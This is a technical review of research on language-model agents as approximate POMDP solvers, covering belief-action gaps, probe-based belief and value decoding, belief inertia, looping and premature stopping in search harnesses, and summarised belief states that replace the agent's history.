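In general, let *b* be the belief, *g*(*s*) the value of being in state *s*, and *T*(*s*, *a*) the state that action *a* leads to. Then for a chosen action *a*,

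gap = maxₐ′ E_b[*g*(*T*(*s*, *a′*))] − E_b[*g*(*T*(*s*, *a*))]

information = E_b[maxₐ′ *g*(*T*(*s*, *a′*))] − maxₐ′ E_b[*g*(*T*(*s*, *a′*))]

where E_b is the average over states weighted by the belief. The middle term cancels when the two are added, which leaves the expected regret.

### A world with nothing hidden

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied this split to 200 runs of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in a 9 by 9 grid world. The agent has to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At every step, the prompt shows the whole grid with coordinates and states whether the agent holds the key. The model writes out its reasoning and then names one of four directions. A move into a wall leaves the agent where it was.

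The prompt omits all earlier steps, but the agent doesn't need them, because its position, the key and the door determine what can happen next. This task is therefore an ordinary MDP, so neither hidden state nor a short memory can explain a bad move.

Okcu and colleagues estimated the agent's beliefs with separate probes for its position, the key and the door, and combined the results into probabilities over the 142 possible states. They did this at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, and again at the end of the reasoning. In the first case, they forced the model to name a direction immediately.

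They estimated its values by inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from an agent's choices to values that would explain them. Their version assumes that the agent is more likely to make a move if it leads to a more valuable state:

Pr(*a* | *s*) = exp(*g*(*T*(*s*, *a*))) ÷ Σₐ′ exp(*g*(*T*(*s*, *a′*)))

The value *g*(*s*) is a weighted sum of the model's average activations in state *s*, with weights fitted to make the observed moves as likely as possible. For example, if the agent usually steps towards the key, the cells nearer the key get higher values.

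The first three rows of the table below are averages over all 3,194 decisions, and the other rows give the probes' accuracy on states not in their training data.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Position decoded exactly | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Position decoded to within one step | 95.5% | 60.8% |
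| Key decoded correctly | 100.0% | 89.5% |

After reasoning, the agent's moves fitted its decoded beliefs better, although those beliefs had become less precise. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make an agent's actions more consistent with its beliefs without making its beliefs about its situation more precise. If so, the agent's main difficulty in this world was using what it had read to choose a move.

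### Whether the gap measures what it should

Part of this fall could come from how the gap is calculated. If an agent edits file B while believing with probability 0.9 that file A is faulty, its gap is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If that probability drops to 0.6 and the agent still edits B, the gap is only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, though the agent has chosen no better. The decoded beliefs in the grid world did become vaguer, so this effect may explain some of the drop from 0.467 to 0.268. Scoring the moves made before and after reasoning against the same belief and the same values would remove the effect, but Okcu and colleagues fitted a separate value model for each condition.

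The inferred values are a bigger problem. On states held out from the fitting, the value model predicted 29.2% of the agent's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. The calculation treats a move that the value model did not predict as a failure to act on belief, but the inferred values may be wrong. In the example with two files, suppose a repair to B is worth 2.5 to the agent and a repair to A is worth 1. Editing B is then worth 0.75 and editing A 0.7, so the gap disappears.

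The loss of precision in the decoded beliefs is also hard to interpret. The prompt always includes the agent's position, and the last few tokens of reasoning may be mostly about the chosen direction. A probe on those tokens could miss the position even if the model can still use it. On 15 states, the model correctly answered which neighbouring cells were walls every time, while the probes' accuracy ranged from 73% to 100% depending on the direction. Okcu and colleagues point out that what a researcher can decode with a probe may differ from what the model uses.

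A control experiment shows that a researcher can decode more from an agent's activations than the agent acts on. In a separate grid of four rooms, Okcu and colleagues fitted the same kind of value model twice, first to the agent's moves and then to the moves of a program that finds shortest paths. Accuracy on test data was 45.4% for the first fit and 96.0% for the second. But because the second fit used the program's moves, some of the information about the route may have come from those moves rather than from the activations.

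The most direct evidence comes from three decisions in which the agent moved into a wall but, when asked about the same grid, correctly answered that this direction was blocked. This evidence doesn't rely on probes, and it doesn't require inferring the agent's values because moving into a wall is a mistake under any plausible values. However, these cases come from a small set of failures chosen for study, and the question may have drawn the model's attention to a wall it had overlooked.

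### Changing the action without changing the belief

In the two-stage account, an agent with settled goals and no new observations has no reason to change its decision. Okcu and colleagues tested this on 1,276 decisions by interrupting the model at many points in its reasoning and forcing it to choose a direction. The preferred direction changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning.

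For 46 of those decisions, they also asked the model after each sentence whether each neighbouring cell was a wall, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The preferred direction changed 682 times, but at least one of the six answers changed between right and wrong in only 14 of these cases. The direction changed from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and all six answers stayed correct in 66 of these cases.

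The questions covered only the agent's immediate surroundings, so this objection to the two-stage account is weaker than it looks. Someone who knows exactly where the walls are still has to work out the shorter way round them, and may change their mind several times while doing so. A POMDP defines the best action for a given belief but ignores the computation needed to find it. An agent has to do that computation, and can get it wrong even when its beliefs are correct. The changes of direction are therefore evidence that the agent plans imperfectly, but its beliefs may still be correct.

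Another experiment is harder to reconcile with any solver that relies on its observations. Okcu and colleagues took the prompt from one decision and attached the start of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. The model then gave the move that matched the attached reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move that matched the grid in the prompt 0.13 to 0.17. Adding one sentence that declared the second-choice direction correct often switched the answer. It did so in every case where the probability of the eventual move was below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where it was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the answer in 9.6% of cases.

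Neither the borrowed reasoning nor the added sentence contained any evidence about the grid. An agent can sensibly rely on its earlier reasoning, since otherwise it would have to start again at every token. But a solver would check that reasoning against the grid when the two conflicted, and this model often didn't.

### Representing the better action

So far the question has been whether the agent knows its situation. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, asked whether agents also represent which action is better. In reinforcement learning, the value of an action is the reward an agent can expect after taking it. Luo and colleagues looked for these values in the activations of two Qwen2.5 models and gpt-oss-20b, before the models wrote anything.

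One of Luo and colleagues' environments is a 5 by 5 grid in which the agent sees only the adjacent cells, though the prompt lists everything it has seen so far. The value of a move depends on the length of the shortest remaining path, with unseen cells treated as free. In the other, WebShop, the agent chooses between products. They estimated the value of each choice by letting the model continue from it 40 times and averaging the rewards. They then compared the model's choice with the one a linear probe ranked highest. The table gives the percentage of decisions in each category.

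| | Both right | Only the probe right | Only the model right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6 | 58.3 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Grid, gpt-oss-20b | 62.2 | 37.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0 | 34.2 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4 | 43.9 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| WebShop, gpt-oss-20b | 42.5 | 39.8 | 12.7 | 5.0 |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4 | 39.8 | 9.5 | 10.3 |

When the models chose wrongly in the grid, the probe was right at least 95% of the time. Luo and colleagues call this pattern value-policy dissociation, meaning that the network represents the values of its options but does not choose according to them.

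This conclusion is weaker if the probe does much of the computation itself. A probe trained on correct answers is a small model with extra training, and it may beat the agent because it has learned something the agent never computed. In WebShop, simple word overlap between the product and the instruction already ranks products well, so the probe may have learned mostly to match words. The grid gives better evidence, because the probe was tested on new maps and ranked moves correctly even when an obstacle made the obvious direction wrong. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the activations, so the network itself had probably computed much of the detour.

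The standard for a wrong move in the grid also differs slightly from the POMDP's. It treats unseen cells as free, though they may contain obstacles, and it leaves out the value of revealing more of the map, so a few of the moves counted as mistakes may have been reasonable exploration.

Luo and colleagues then tried to make the models use the values by pushing the activations in the direction the probe reads, but this had small and inconsistent effects on the models' choices. Similarly, Okcu and colleagues found that their targeted edits produced the intended move in 3.6% of cases, the same as random edits. A direction that is good for reading information can therefore be a poor one for controlling behaviour.

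Luo and colleagues got better results with a different edit. They compared activations between pairs of cases in which the values of the options differ, and trained a map from differences in value to differences in activation. During a run, they used the probe to pick the better action and the map to produce the edit. Success in the grid rose from 14% to 30% for the smallest model, from 58% to 64% for gpt-oss-20b, and from 59% to 68% for the largest. In WebShop, the largest model's average reward rose from 0.358 to 0.452.

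This change comes from the formalism, because action values are a concept from MDPs, and it improved agents without changing their weights. Two things weaken the result. The grid tests used only 100 maps, so the smaller gains could be partly due to luck, and the method replaced moves into known obstacles with better ones, which may account for part of the improvement. Luo and colleagues compared their edits with random ones of the same size, but only for their effect on the models' preferences, not for success over whole runs.

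### Facts right, action wrong

Other researchers have compared an agent's actions with what it writes, so a misleading probe cannot explain any gap they find. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) used a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. A standard rule scores each option by its average reward so far plus a bonus for having been tried rarely, then picks the option with the highest score. The model had to calculate these scores and then choose. Its working identified the right option in 89% of cases, but it often failed to choose that option.

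Reasoning can close the gap when the decision follows from a single judgment. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compared models' judgments about whether a task needed an external tool with whether they then called one. It took the share of cases where the model judged correctly but acted wrongly, and subtracted the share where it judged wrongly but acted correctly. On tasks that all required tools, the difference was 42.6 points for a large Qwen3 model without extended reasoning and 2.0 points for the version with it. This supports the direction of Okcu and colleagues' result, using a method that needs no inferred values. It also suggests that Luo and colleagues may have measured the problem near its worst, because their Qwen models had no reasoning mode and gpt-oss-20b ran with its reasoning set to low.

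*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026), which reports less encouraging results, pairs each decision with separate questions about the facts relevant to it. It judges the decision only by information the agent could see. Failing to act on known facts was the largest source of error for every strong system tested, including a reasoning model. Sometimes a system knew the individual facts but failed to combine them. In other cases, an irrelevant cue misled it, or it chose the wrong next subgoal.

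The last two results may differ because of how much reasoning the agent has to do between the facts and the action. Once a model has judged that it needs a tool, it only has to call one. An agent choosing its next subgoal has to combine several facts, and it can get each of them right but still draw the wrong conclusion. The coding agent also has to combine facts. It might answer correctly that parse() now returns a record and that another function subtracts one date from another, and still not conclude that the function will fail.

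### When the belief itself fails to change

Agents also fail at the first stage, before they choose an action. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, describe an agent that is looking for a knife, reads that there is one on a countertop, and keeps searching. They collected 100 cases from trained agents in ALFWorld in which the agent's reasoning ignored what it had just observed.

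Wang and colleagues measured belief by adding a yes-or-no question to the history and comparing the model's scores for the two answers. To remove any bias towards one answer, they subtracted the same measurement made without the history. Before the agent acted, it favoured neither answer. After it acted but before it saw the result, it strongly favoured the wrong answer. After it saw the result, its belief moved slightly towards the truth but still favoured the wrong answer. They call this *belief inertia*.

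This behavior is inconsistent with correct updating. Even if the agent initially gave only a 5% chance that a knife was on the countertop, and the environment's descriptions were wrong 1% of the time, reading that the knife was there should raise its belief to 84%. If the descriptions of the simulated household are accurate, the belief should rise even further.

When Wang and colleagues cut the history to the last two turns, 95% of these failures persisted, so a crowded context doesn't explain them. When they added a true description of the situation to the prompt, the measured belief became correct and the agents succeeded much more often. This suggests the agents could act well once they had the right belief. However, the description also repeated the observation the agents had neglected, and the repetition alone may have helped by making that observation more prominent.

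Wang and colleagues chose cases in which the agent's next thought was wrong. Their measure of belief agrees with the next thought more than 90% of the time, so they were likely to find wrong beliefs in these cases. The study shows when the wrong belief forms and that it persists despite contrary evidence, but because of how the cases were chosen, it does not show how often agents update correctly.

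Their remedy makes the agent update its beliefs by writing out what it expected, whether the observation agreed, and what it now believes. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, this raised success on unseen ALFWorld tasks from 70.8% to 79.1%, and on unseen tasks in ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, from 52.8% to 70.8%. DeepSeek V3.2, a much larger model that they only prompted, gained 2.2 points on ALFWorld, or about three tasks. The method follows the POMDP less closely than its description suggests, because the formula for the expectation already includes the new observation. The model therefore states what it would have predicted after it has seen the result. As with the written forecasts of Ge and colleagues, the benefit may come from making the model compare an expectation with a result.

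### Decisions that take one step

The strongest evidence that models act on their beliefs comes from simpler decisions. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a diagnosis, which the models could decline to give.

Yamin and colleagues wanted to test whether any sensible agent with the reported belief could have made these decisions, without assuming what the agent values. They still had to restrict the possible values, because any behaviour can be made to look optimal if the values can be chosen freely, just as it can if the reward can be. They therefore let the value of a diagnosis depend only on the diagnosis and on whether the patient has the condition.

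If a model acts on the probability it reports, its choices should shift towards actions that are better if the patient is ill as that probability rises. Among patients with the same reported probability, the diagnosis should also carry no further information about who is ill. Suppose a model reports a 30% probability of illness for a group of patients, but half of those it diagnoses as ill turn out to be ill, compared with a fifth of the others. The model then used information in its diagnoses that it left out of its reports.

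Yamin and colleagues tested four models on four medical tasks. The models' choices shifted in the right direction in most of the 16 combinations, with one clear violation. The second prediction failed in all 16, though only by a small amount for GPT-5 with high reasoning. For that model, knowing the diagnosis as well as the reported probability reduced the error in predicting illness by about 5% on average, compared with 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

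Unlike in the other failures, these models' actions reflected information that was missing from their statements. The wall-hitting agent, for example, stated a fact but did not act on it. An agent's reported beliefs can therefore leave out information that guides its actions, as well as include information that does not.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single degree of belief could account for a model's different answers about the same case. The cases involved screening for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked the model 16 questions, which included stating a probability, betting at various odds, and making decisions with stated penalties for each type of error. They inferred a degree of belief from some of the answers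 and used it to predict the others.

For the most capable models, the inferred belief ranked held-out answers correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the best models, the reported probability alone retained over 90% of this predictive power above chance. Weaker models were less consistent, and often required a higher probability before acting when the same choice was posed as a bet. Wilder is an author of both studies, so they are not fully independent, but together they are good evidence that capable models' answers to such questions follow something like a belief.

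These decisions are easy once the belief is known, because the model only compares a probability with a threshold and no later decision depends on the result. Smolin and Wilder note that they have not tested sequences of decisions. Their strongest models are also newer and more capable than those in the grid studies, so the better results could come from the models, the simpler task or both. Running these models in the grid world would help separate the explanations.

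They also found that a model's belief depends partly on the text it has already written. They sampled several passages of reasoning about one case, with the same evidence each time, and asked for a probability after each passage. About half of the variation in the answers came from which passage the model was continuing. This differs from a Bayesian's belief, which depends only on the evidence. The moves in the grid world similarly followed borrowed reasoning.

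### The task and the solver

An agent's task can still be described as a POMDP when the agent fails in these ways. The grid world remains an MDP when the agent walks into a wall, and we can use its formal description to identify the move as a mistake. The evidence is relevant to the stronger claim that the agent behaves like a solver. That claim is a fair approximation for capable models making isolated decisions under uncertainty, but a poor one for the smaller models that researchers have examined over many steps.

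The main risk for engineers who assume the agent is a solver is that they will try to fix every failure by supplying more information. That works when the agent lacks evidence, and it may work when the coding agent has read the test failures but still believes in its repair. If the agent reports a 40% chance that the repair will break something and submits it anyway, more reasoning or a harness that refuses untested submissions is a better remedy than another test result. The decomposition of regret helps separate these cases even though the agent is not a solver.

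Okcu and colleagues could list all 142 states in their study and knew where every move led, but nobody can do this for a real repository. Two engineers might also disagree about what the agent believes, since one might train a probe and the other might ask the agent. They can still ask the agent, before it submits, how likely its code is to pass the tests, check over many runs whether those probabilities match the results, and see whether the agent runs more tests when it reports more doubt.

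## Searching, looping and stopping too early

An agent can nearly always run one more test or open one more file before it submits. POMDP theory gives a definite answer to whether it should, because the theory measures the value of information in the same units as reward. A language model that continues a log of commands only has to write a plausible next command, which it can do without working out whether another check is worthwhile.

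### When another look pays

The value of a look is the reward the agent can expect if it decides after looking, minus the reward it can expect if it decides now:

value of looking = average over results *o* of [best expected reward after seeing *o*] − best expected reward now

A look has value only if at least one possible result would change the decision. A solver looks again if the value of doing so, including the value of any further looks the result might make worthwhile, outweighs the resources it uses.

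Suppose a coding agent is searching a repository for a setting that controls how dates are printed. There is a 60% chance that such a setting exists, and if it does, each new query has a 50% chance of finding it. Finding it is worth 1 and giving up is worth 0.

| Failed queries so far | Chance that the setting exists | Expected gain from one more query |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 43% | 0.21 |
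| 2 | 27% | 0.14 |
| 3 | 16% | 0.08 |
| 4 | 9% | 0.04 |

The agent should give up after four failures if the penalty per query is 0.05, and after two if it is 0.15. The expected gain from another query falls with every failure, so once it drops below the penalty, no later query will be worth making.

To follow this rule, the agent has to remember what it has tried. An agent that forgets its failures always calculates an expected gain of 0.30, so it keeps searching until the harness stops it. It may also repeat a query, which is useless if the repository hasn't changed because it returns the same text.

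The comparison can also favor waiting to answer, just as it favored having the coding agent run the full test suite before submitting. A model that responds as soon as it has a plausible answer misses the benefit of checking further.

Agents can also explore too little because their notes are too definite. In *Belief Memory*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that gets repeated timeouts from a service and records that the service has failed. If the agent treats this as certain, a retry has no value because no result could change its belief. The agent never tries again, so it never discovers that the service was only limiting requests temporarily. They call this *self-reinforcing error*. If the agent had kept a 30% chance that the problem was temporary, and a working service were worth 1, a retry would have been worth 0.30.

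An agent that skips these calculations should therefore repeat queries, neglect alternatives and answer too soon. We have to observe language models to find out whether they skip them, because the theory doesn't cover that.

### The Context Gathering Decision Process

Kausik and colleagues designed a special kind of POMDP for agents that search, which they call the Context Gathering Decision Process. It has these parts:

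- *q* is the task, such as a question about a codebase.
- *c* is the hidden corpus, which is too large for the context window.
- *A* is the set of actions, which are tool calls plus a final action that returns an answer.
- *F*(*a*, *c*) is the observation function, which gives the text that tool call *a* returns from corpus *c*.
- Success(*q*, *c*, answer) is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise.
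- λ sets how heavily the cost of each tool call, in tokens or waiting time, counts against success.

The best policy maximizes the average, over many tasks, of

Success(*q*, *c*, answer) − λ Σₜ Cost(*a*ₜ)

This model covers shell commands run on a codebase, a search engine on the web, or a retrieval tool on a store of old conversations. It has no transition function, because searching doesn't change the corpus. It therefore implies that repeating a tool call is a waste unless the harness has dropped the earlier result. That implication could be wrong, and the model doesn't fit an agent that edits the files it searches.

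To solve such a problem, Kausik and colleagues propose a loop built on *predicates*, which are statements the agent can check with its tools, such as "parse() returns a date". Each round has four steps:

1. **Stop?** If the facts collected so far settle the task, the agent answers.
2. **Act.** Otherwise, it makes a tool call aimed at the most important open question.
3. **Observe.** The harness runs the call and returns the result.
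4. **Update.** The agent records new facts, marks questions that they answer, and adds any new questions they raise.

The belief state is a list of facts and open questions. After each tool call, a short, separate model call revises the list using the new result. The harness then discards the result, so the agent's next prompt contains the list but not the text it came from. When the list exceeds ten items, another model call cuts it to six by merging and dropping items.

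This belief state contains no probabilities. Kausik and colleagues connect it to the theory by saying that the language model does approximate Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current belief, and acts as if it were true. Their experiments don't test this description, because they ran the models at temperature zero, where a model always writes its most likely next token and draws nothing at random.

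### How often agents loop or stop early

Kausik and colleagues examined four existing harnesses, all running gpt-4o-mini, a small and now dated model. IRCoT alternates sentences of reasoning with searches. ReAct cycles through a thought, an action and its result, much like the coding agent in earlier sections. MemGPT gives the model tools for editing its own memory. Iter-RetGen searches for a fixed four rounds and uses each draft answer as the next query.

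The agents answered 1,275 questions about long conversations (LoCoMo), 500 that require linking several Wikipedia facts (MuSiQue), and 260 about code repositories (SWE-QA-Pro). The table shows the counts as percentages of episodes. An episode counts as looping if at least two successive pairs of queries overlap by more than half their words, and as stopping early if the agent gave a wrong answer after one or two rounds.

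| Harness | LoCoMo: looped | LoCoMo: stopped early | MuSiQue: looped | MuSiQue: stopped early | SWE-QA-Pro: looped | SWE-QA-Pro: stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRCoT | 19% | 5% | 23% | 15% | 76% | 6% |
| ReAct | 5% | 1% | 29% | 1% | 20% | 0% |
| MemGPT | 2% | 11% | 35% | 12% | 27% | 1% |
| Iter-RetGen | 77% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 14% | 0% |

Agents both loop and stop too early, as predicted, and looping is more common in most cases. One agent, asked to identify a city from a chain of clues about a gold rush, switched between two framings of the question for ten rounds and got the answer wrong. Another, asked who performed at a birthday concert, searched once, didn't find the name and declared the question unanswerable.

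Kausik and colleagues conjecture that models stop early because their training rewarded them for answering as soon as a plausible answer appeared. This probably can't be the whole explanation, because the same model stopped early on 15% of MuSiQue questions in IRCoT but on only 1% in ReAct, where it has to choose an explicit action to finish. The harness evidently matters a lot. Iter-RetGen can't stop early, and some of its loops come from reusing draft answers as queries.

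These counts also don't show that the agents misjudged the value of information. A wrong answer after two rounds may be bad luck, and a solver would sometimes accept that risk if each search carried a large penalty. To call a stop premature in the theory's sense, we would need to know what the agent believed at the time and how likely another search was to help.

### Keeping notes and halting stagnant searches

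Kausik and colleagues tried two fixes. One replaces the agent's history with the list of facts and open questions. The other, the *exhaustion gate*, is a rule in the harness that ends an unproductive search.

The gate measures how similar the latest query is to recent ones by dividing the number of distinct words two queries share by the number that appear in either. It also measures what fraction of the retrieved passages are new. With the best settings, the search counts as stagnant when the similarity is at least 0.6 and at most 30% of the passages are new. After two stagnant rounds in a row, the harness makes the agent answer with what it has.

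A stronger model graded each answer to produce the scores below. The last two columns show the gate's effect on the unmodified harnesses.

| Questions | Harness | Score as built | Score with notes | Gate: change in score | Gate: tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | IRCoT | 63.0 | 65.4 | +3.3 | 13% |
| LoCoMo | ReAct | 65.1 | 66.6 | +0.2 | −2% |
| LoCoMo | Iter-RetGen | 67.3 | 65.9 | −5.2 | −8% |
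| LoCoMo | MemGPT | 57.2 | 62.5 | −0.1 | 6% |
| MuSiQue | IRCoT | 14.4 | 25.9 | +5.7 | 9% |
| MuSiQue | ReAct | 29.6 | 36.8 | +0.8 | −2% |
| MuSiQue | Iter-RetGen | 37.1 | 39.6 | −2.6 | −1% |
| MuSiQue | MemGPT | 31.4 | 34.4 | +1.8 | 31% |
| SWE-QA-Pro | IRCoT | 27.3 | 34.6 | +16.2 | 39% |
| SWE-QA-Pro | ReAct | 39.8 | 43.0 | +2.3 | −3% |
| SWE-QA-Pro | Iter-RetGen | 50.9 | 51.4 | −0.7 | 0% |
| SWE-QA-Pro | MemGPT | 48.9 | 47.7 | +2.2 | 45% |

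The headline gain from notes is 11.4 points, for IRCoT on MuSiQue. The median gain over the twelve rows is about 2.8 points, and six of the twelve are statistically significant. On LoCoMo, notes raised the scores of IRCoT and ReAct by 5.8 points on questions that had an answer but lowered them by 4.0 and 6.4 points on questions that had none. The notes seem to have made these two agents more likely to attempt an answer.

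All these figures are for notes in ordinary prose. Kausik and colleagues also tried a structured format with separate fields for facts and open questions, which looks more like the belief state in their theory. It did worse than prose in nearly every pairing, and significantly worse than the unmodified harness in three of the twelve. They argue that rigid formats interfere with the model's reasoning. However, the two versions also used different instructions, which may explain the worse results better than the format does. The structured version required the model to state exactly what evidence was missing, and in the three cases they examined for each of two harnesses, between 38% and 57% of the model's open questions were statements that there was no evidence.

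The gate's headline saving is 39% of tokens, for IRCoT on SWE-QA-Pro. MemGPT saved slightly more there, but the median saving is about 3%. ReAct used slightly more tokens with the gate, because the gate rarely fired and each forced answer requires an extra call. In Iter-RetGen, the gate could fire only in the final round, too late to save any tokens.

Ending a search early adds no evidence, so IRCoT's 16-point improvement on SWE-QA-Pro must have come from better use of the evidence the agent already had. IRCoT usually ran to its limit of ten rounds on these questions, but with the gate, the harness stopped 80% of the runs early, after about four rounds on average, and asked directly for an answer. Some of the gain may come from that request rather than from stopping at the right time.

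Asking the model whether to stop worked badly. When told to continue unless there was clear evidence of stagnation, it used 159% more tokens than with no such check and scored 3.3 points lower. With neutral instructions, it used 56% fewer tokens but scored 5.0 points lower. A simple count of repeated words and passages did better than either set of instructions. Kausik and colleagues tested only one model, however, and newer ones may estimate their own progress more accurately.

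### Other replacements for the history

Several groups have built agents that act on something closer to a belief state than a log. *ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) has the model, after each result, rewrite a short description of what it knows and then choose an action based on that description alone. *PABU* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to track which stage of the task it has reached and to decide which observations to keep. *Belief-State Engine* computes exact probabilities outside the model and puts only those in the prompt. *Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) maintains a structured record of the world and a list of what the agent still has to learn or do.

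| Source | What the model reads instead of the history | Compared with | Result | Where the full history did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidayan and colleagues | A written belief | The same model, trained with its full history | 9.0 wrong guesses against 9.7 in a code-breaking game | Many tests without training; a programming task, 51.9% of tests passed against 47.9% |
| Jiang and colleagues | The current stage, actions tried during it, available actions, saved observations | The best earlier model trained on the same runs | 81.0% success against 65.4% over eight environments | Two tool-use environments, 60% against 35% and 90% against 75% |
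| *Belief-State Engine* | Exact probabilities | A model shown only the latest observation | 95% success against 80% on the tiger problem | No comparison with the full history |
| Luo and colleagues | World state, goal and open gaps | The same model with its full history | 4 to 26 points higher in twelve comparisons | None, except against versions with parts removed |

#### Beliefs that models write for themselves

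Without training, models often lose more than they gain when written beliefs replace their full history. Lidayan and colleagues tested DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in five games and dialogues, and success fell by as much as 50%, 58% and 17% respectively. The drop often came from mistakes in the written beliefs, especially in code-breaking games that need careful deduction. A model might wrongly conclude that the code contained no repeated digits, or record a guess it had never made. It could have corrected the mistake from the full history, but without that history the mistake persisted until a new result contradicted it.

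The written beliefs were usually much shorter than the history they replaced, but in two guessing games Gemini copied every answer word for word, so its belief grew longer than the history.

Lidayan and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5 models to write better beliefs. In a game where the agent has to find a three-character code, the history determines which characters are still possible in each position. Their method, *belief grading*, calculates these sets and rewards the model when its written belief matches them. The 7-billion-parameter model made 9.0 wrong guesses per game on average, compared with 10.8 after the same training without grading. A 14-billion-parameter model improved from 9.8 to 8.3, the same as with its full history, while using about half as much text at its longest step.

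This is the fair comparison required by the third test of usefulness. The change is close to the theory because the reward depends on whether the agent has drawn the right conclusions about a hidden state. But this reward can only be used where the right conclusions can be calculated, which is possible in a small game but not in a repository.

For a programming task in which the agent questions a simulated user, a more general grader rewards a belief if the model can reconstruct the latest observation from it. Using this grader raised the share of tests passed from 45.5% to 47.9%, a difference that chance could explain. In theory, a belief state should keep what an observation reveals about the hidden state and can discard the rest, as the running count does in the tiger problem. Rewarding reconstruction instead encourages the model to keep details that no later decision needs.

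#### Tracking progress

Jiang and colleagues address looping by recording failed attempts in the agent's belief. When an action fails to finish the current stage, such as finding the milk, the harness adds the action to a list that the model reads before trying again. The model keeps few past observations and averaged 9.5 steps per task, compared with 13.0 for an earlier model that read its full history.

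In ALFWorld, Jiang and colleagues' comparison of training methods attributes 36 of the 41.5 percentage points gained to better training examples, with the full history still in place. A small model trained on the original actions with its full history succeeded on 48.5% of tasks. Training only on actions that advanced the task raised this to 80.5%. Replacing the unhelpful actions with the next useful one, instead of dropping them, raised it to 84.5%. Replacing the history with their belief state then raised it to 90.0%.

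The remaining 5.5 points are a fairer estimate of what the belief state adds than the 15.6-point advantage across eight environments, which combines the effects of the two changes. The results for the two tool-use environments also show that this larger advantage doesn't appear everywhere. The belief state also halved the number of tokens the model had to read.

#### Exact probabilities

In *Belief-State Engine*, an agent given exact probabilities in its prompt listened 1.45 times on average before opening a door. Two other agents always opened a door immediately. One saw only the latest observation, and the other kept its own belief in words instead of receiving the computed probabilities. The comparison with the second agent is weak evidence for probabilities over prose, because the probabilities recorded in its written belief never changed from 50–50.

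The success rates also come from only 40 games. When the same agent played another 25 games under the same settings, its success rate fell from 95% to 84% and its average reward from about +3 to −9. Each wrong door subtracts 100 from the reward, so a few games can change the average a lot.

A control experiment gives better evidence about looping. It removed the step that learns from observations, so the belief stayed at 50–50 whatever the agent heard. The agent then listened 19 times per game on average, and 23 of the 25 games ran out of time. The model's way of choosing actions was unchanged and was not at fault. It looped because its record of what it knew never changed, like the searching agent that forgets its failures.

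#### Detecting a search that has gone nowhere

Luo and colleagues divide the agent's remaining work into two lists. *Epistemic gaps* are things the agent has yet to learn, such as which functions call parse(). *Achievement gaps* are things it has yet to do, such as making parse() accept a date with no day. This division is unnecessary in a POMDP, where reward determines the value of both learning and doing. Luo and colleagues have no such reward measure, so separate lists are a reasonable substitute.

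After each turn the agent updates its record, and another model call checks it for contradictions, such as a microwave listed as both open and closed. The harness then calculates a health score from the last few turns:

health = 1 − max over the two kinds of gap of [*P* × max(*S*, *R*)]

*P* is the fraction of gaps that have stayed open throughout, *S* is the fraction of turns without progress, and *R* measures how often the relevant part of the world has returned to an earlier state. If three of four gaps have stayed open and four of the last five turns made no progress, the score is at most 1 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.4. When the score falls below a threshold, the harness continues the run, identifies whether the agent is stalled, looping or off task, and adds a matching restriction to the next prompt.

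This method did better than using the full history with three models from 2026 on all four benchmarks, which cover household tasks, tool use, faults in software systems and medical diagnosis. The median gain was about 10 points. It also found stalled episodes with every model, so looping is not limited to older ones. Kimi-K3 stalled in 74% of the software-fault cases and GLM-5.3 in 53%, but Kimi-K3 still found slightly more of the faults. Stalling is therefore a poor guide to which model will do better, although the method's own detector counted the stalls.

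The gains depended on more than the belief state. Without the check for contradictions, two of the twelve scores fell below those of the full-history agent, and without the detection of stalled searches, another two did. For Qwen3.7-Plus on the software faults, the complete method also used five times as many tokens as the full-history agent, mostly to maintain and check the record. Luo and colleagues didn't compare it with a full-history agent that used the same number of tokens, for example by making several attempts and choosing the most common answer, so part of the gain may come from the extra computation.

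### Whether a checklist would do as well

A sceptic can accept that these changes help and still deny that POMDP theory contributed much to them. People already make lists to keep their place, and programmers have long written code that stops a process when it repeats itself. The exhaustion gate counts repeated words but doesn't calculate the value of another search, which under the theory should determine whether to continue. Kausik and colleagues describe their framework as a guide to design that provides no mathematical bounds.

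The objection is right about most of the gains, but it doesn't account for the decision these systems share to throw the record away, whereas a checklist is normally added to the record. Discarding the record would be strange without a reason to believe that a good summary loses nothing. That reason comes from the theory of sufficient statistics, and both Lidayan et al. and Jiang et al. give it.

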